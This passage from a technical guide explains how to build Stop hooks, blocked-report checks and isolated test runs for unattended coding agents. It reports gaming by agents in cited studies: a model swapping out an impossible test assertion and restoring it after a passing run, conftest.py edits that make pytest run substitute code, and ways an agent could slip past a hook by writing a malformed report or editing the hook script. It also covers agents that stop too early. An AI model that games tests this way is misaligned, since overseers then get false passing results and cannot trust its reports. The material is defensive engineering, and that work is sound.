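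The three-turn rule can also conflict with Codex's protection against loops. If the agent finds the contradiction in the first turn and only repeats its explanation in the second, Codex doesn't start a third turn, because the second made no tool call. The goal then stays active but idle. An agent that reruns the tests each turn does reach three turns, but it learns nothing new from the two extra runs.

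Neither Huntley's loop nor Anthropic's Ralph plugin has a phrase for a blocked task. In the plugin, a user can choose a promise that is true in both cases, such as "TESTS PASS OR BLOCKED REPORT WRITTEN". A shell loop can look for a second phrase:

```
blocked=0
until python3 -m pytest -q; do
  cat PROMPT.md | claude -p | tee /tmp/ralph_reply.txt
  if grep -qx "RALPH BLOCKED" /tmp/ralph_reply.txt
  then blocked=$((blocked + 1))
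  else blocked=0
  fi
  if [ "$blocked" -ge 2 ]; then break; fi
done
```

`PROMPT.md` has to explain when the agent may use the phrase. The `-x` option requires the phrase to be alone on a line, so mentioning it in a sentence doesn't count. The loop ends after two blocked rounds in a row. Each round starts a new agent, so the second agent can check the first one's conclusion, though the check is less independent if the second agent reads that conclusion in the plan.

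### A blocked report for the bookkeeping hook

OpenAI recommends that a blocked Codex goal end with the attempted paths, the evidence, the blocker and the next input needed. The same four items work for a Stop hook. For the bookkeeping library, the agent could write them to a file called `blocked.json`:

```json
{
  "failing": ["tests/test_format.py::test_thousands_separator"],
  "obstacle": "Two tests expect different text from format_amount(1000).",
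  "evidence": "test_thousands_separator asserts '1,000.00'; test_plain_amount asserts '1000.00'.",
  "attempts": ["Added the separator. test_thousands_separator passed and test_plain_amount failed, so I undid the change."],
  "unblock": "Decide which format is correct and change the other test."
}
```

The list of failing tests lets the script compare the report with its own test run. This function does the comparison:

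```python
from pathlib import Path

REPORT = Path(os.environ.get("CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR", ".")) / "blocked.json"
FIELDS = ("failing", "obstacle", "evidence", "attempts", "unblock")

def problem_with_report(failing):
    try:
        report = json.loads(REPORT.read_text())
        missing = [name for name in FIELDS if not report.get(name)]
        if missing:
            return "blocked.json lacks: " + ", ".join(missing)
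        if set(report["failing"]) != failing:
            return "blocked.json does not list the tests that fail now."
    except Exception as error:
        return f"blocked.json is not usable: {error}"
    return None
```

The function catches every exception because a Stop hook that crashes lets the turn end. Without this, an agent could get past the hook by writing a malformed report.

The next lines belong in the branch for failing tests, after the script has set `output` and before it checks its limits or blocks:

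```python
failing = {line.split()[1] for line in result.stdout.splitlines()
           if line.startswith("FAILED ")}

if REPORT.exists():
    problem = problem_with_report(failing)
    if problem is None:
        print(json.dumps({
            "systemMessage": "Blocked, not done.\n"
                             + REPORT.read_text() + "\n" + output
        }))
        sys.exit(0)
    output += "\n" + problem
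```

If the report is acceptable, the turn ends and the user sees it next to the script's own test results, which show progress the report may leave out. In a study by Chen and colleagues, a model rated 3,149 escalation reports. By its ratings, almost all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe the agent's own progress.

The agent has to know about the exit, so both the original prompt and the hook's reason should contain a text like this:

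```
If no change to the library can make these tests pass, do not edit the
tests and do not write code that detects them. Write blocked.json with
the fields failing, obstacle, evidence, attempts and unblock, then stop.
```

The project's `.gitignore` should list `blocked.json`, because otherwise the progress counter would treat a new report as progress. The script doesn't delete the file after accepting it, so an unrelated question later won't send the agent back to work while the same test still fails. Once the user has settled the format, they have to delete the file, or the agent could stop because of the old report.

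To test the exit, the author can save the example report in the project and run the script by hand. The script should print a `systemMessage`. If the author then changes the test name in the report and runs the script again, it should print a block that mentions the mismatch.

The script can't determine whether the obstacle is real, but it can check part of the evidence if the agent saves its attempt as a patch. The script then applies the patch to a copy of the project and runs the tests. Here `test_thousands_separator` should pass and `test_plain_amount` should fail. Those results confirm what happened in this attempt, but a reader must compare the two assertions to see that no other attempt would succeed.

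### Keeping the tests out of reach

A hook that runs before each tool call can block edits to the `tests` folder, but the agent may still change a file there with a shell command. Comparing the files with the starting commit reveals such a change only if it remains at the end. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet replaced the impossible assertion, ran the tests and then restored the file. An evaluator that reads the conversation might accept that passing run, but a script that runs the tests itself after the file is restored would not.

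It is safer still to run the original tests against the agent's code. These commands copy the project, replace its tests with those from the starting commit and run them:

```
check=$(mktemp -d)
cp -R . "$check"
rm -rf "$check/tests"
git archive a41c9e0 tests | tar -x -C "$check"
cd "$check" && python3 -m pytest -q
```

Edits to the tests then have no effect on the result. If the project has a `conftest.py` or a `pytest` configuration in its main folder, the `git archive` command should include it. The unsafe requests that Chen and colleagues recorded included changes to `conftest.py` that made `pytest` run substitute code instead of the library. The copy doesn't protect against library code that recognises a test.

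The hook also needs protection from the agent, which could edit the bookkeeping script and its settings because they are inside the project. In an unattended run, the script and its saved counts should be stored where the agent's user account can't write.

### Whether an easy exit makes agents give up early

An agent that can end a run by declaring the task blocked might do so whenever the work gets difficult. Trail of Bits found that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when instructed to read everything. The team now asks Codex to look for loopholes that a lazy model could use to satisfy a goal, and closes them before the run starts. Agents also often stop early without the option to declare a task blocked. In DeployBench, a benchmark that Matter summarises, agents stopped too soon in 102 of 181 failed runs because they relied on incomplete checks.

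In the experiments that let agents escalate, only a few gave up too early. In the runs by Chen and colleagues with temporary faults, ten agents escalated with an empty patch, although the environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of the ten were GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. In Matter's experiments, no agent escalated on the repository that it could set up properly, but that was a single easy repository, so the result is weak evidence about repairs that take hours.

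One safeguard is to require evidence suited to the obstacle. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an import error alone wasn't enough evidence that a package was unavailable. The agent also had to try to install or download it. Trail of Bits built a tool, `aicov`, that records which lines Codex has read, so a claim to have searched the whole codebase can be checked against that record.

Requiring a **minimum number of attempts** makes sense for faults that may be temporary. Three attempts would have been enough for the temporary faults in that study. When tests contradict each other, more attempts don't help once the agent has compared the assertions, and they prolong the period in which the unsafe requests occurred. A script that counts attempts also can't easily distinguish a new idea from a reworded old one. The bookkeeping hook therefore requires only one attempt, while a hook for network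 problems might require three, spread over several minutes.

A **second reader** can make judgments that the script cannot. For the bookkeeping library, an agent hook could read both tests and decide whether they require different results from the same call. In Ghosh's study, a model acting as judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged only 5 of 202 honest runs. However, it was judging code that had passed the tests, not a claim that no code can pass them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a judge asked for more work on most of the correct patches it reviewed. A reader that strict would also send honest agents back to work, so the hook still needs its limits.

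Giving up too early does less harm than faking a solution. If an agent gives up too early, the user reads a short report, sees that the obstacle isn't real and restarts the work. A faked package or a special case can stay in the project for months because the tests pass. For most teams, it is therefore better to start by requiring one well-documented attempt before the agent may stop, and to raise the requirement only if the reports show that agents are giving up on tasks they could have finished.
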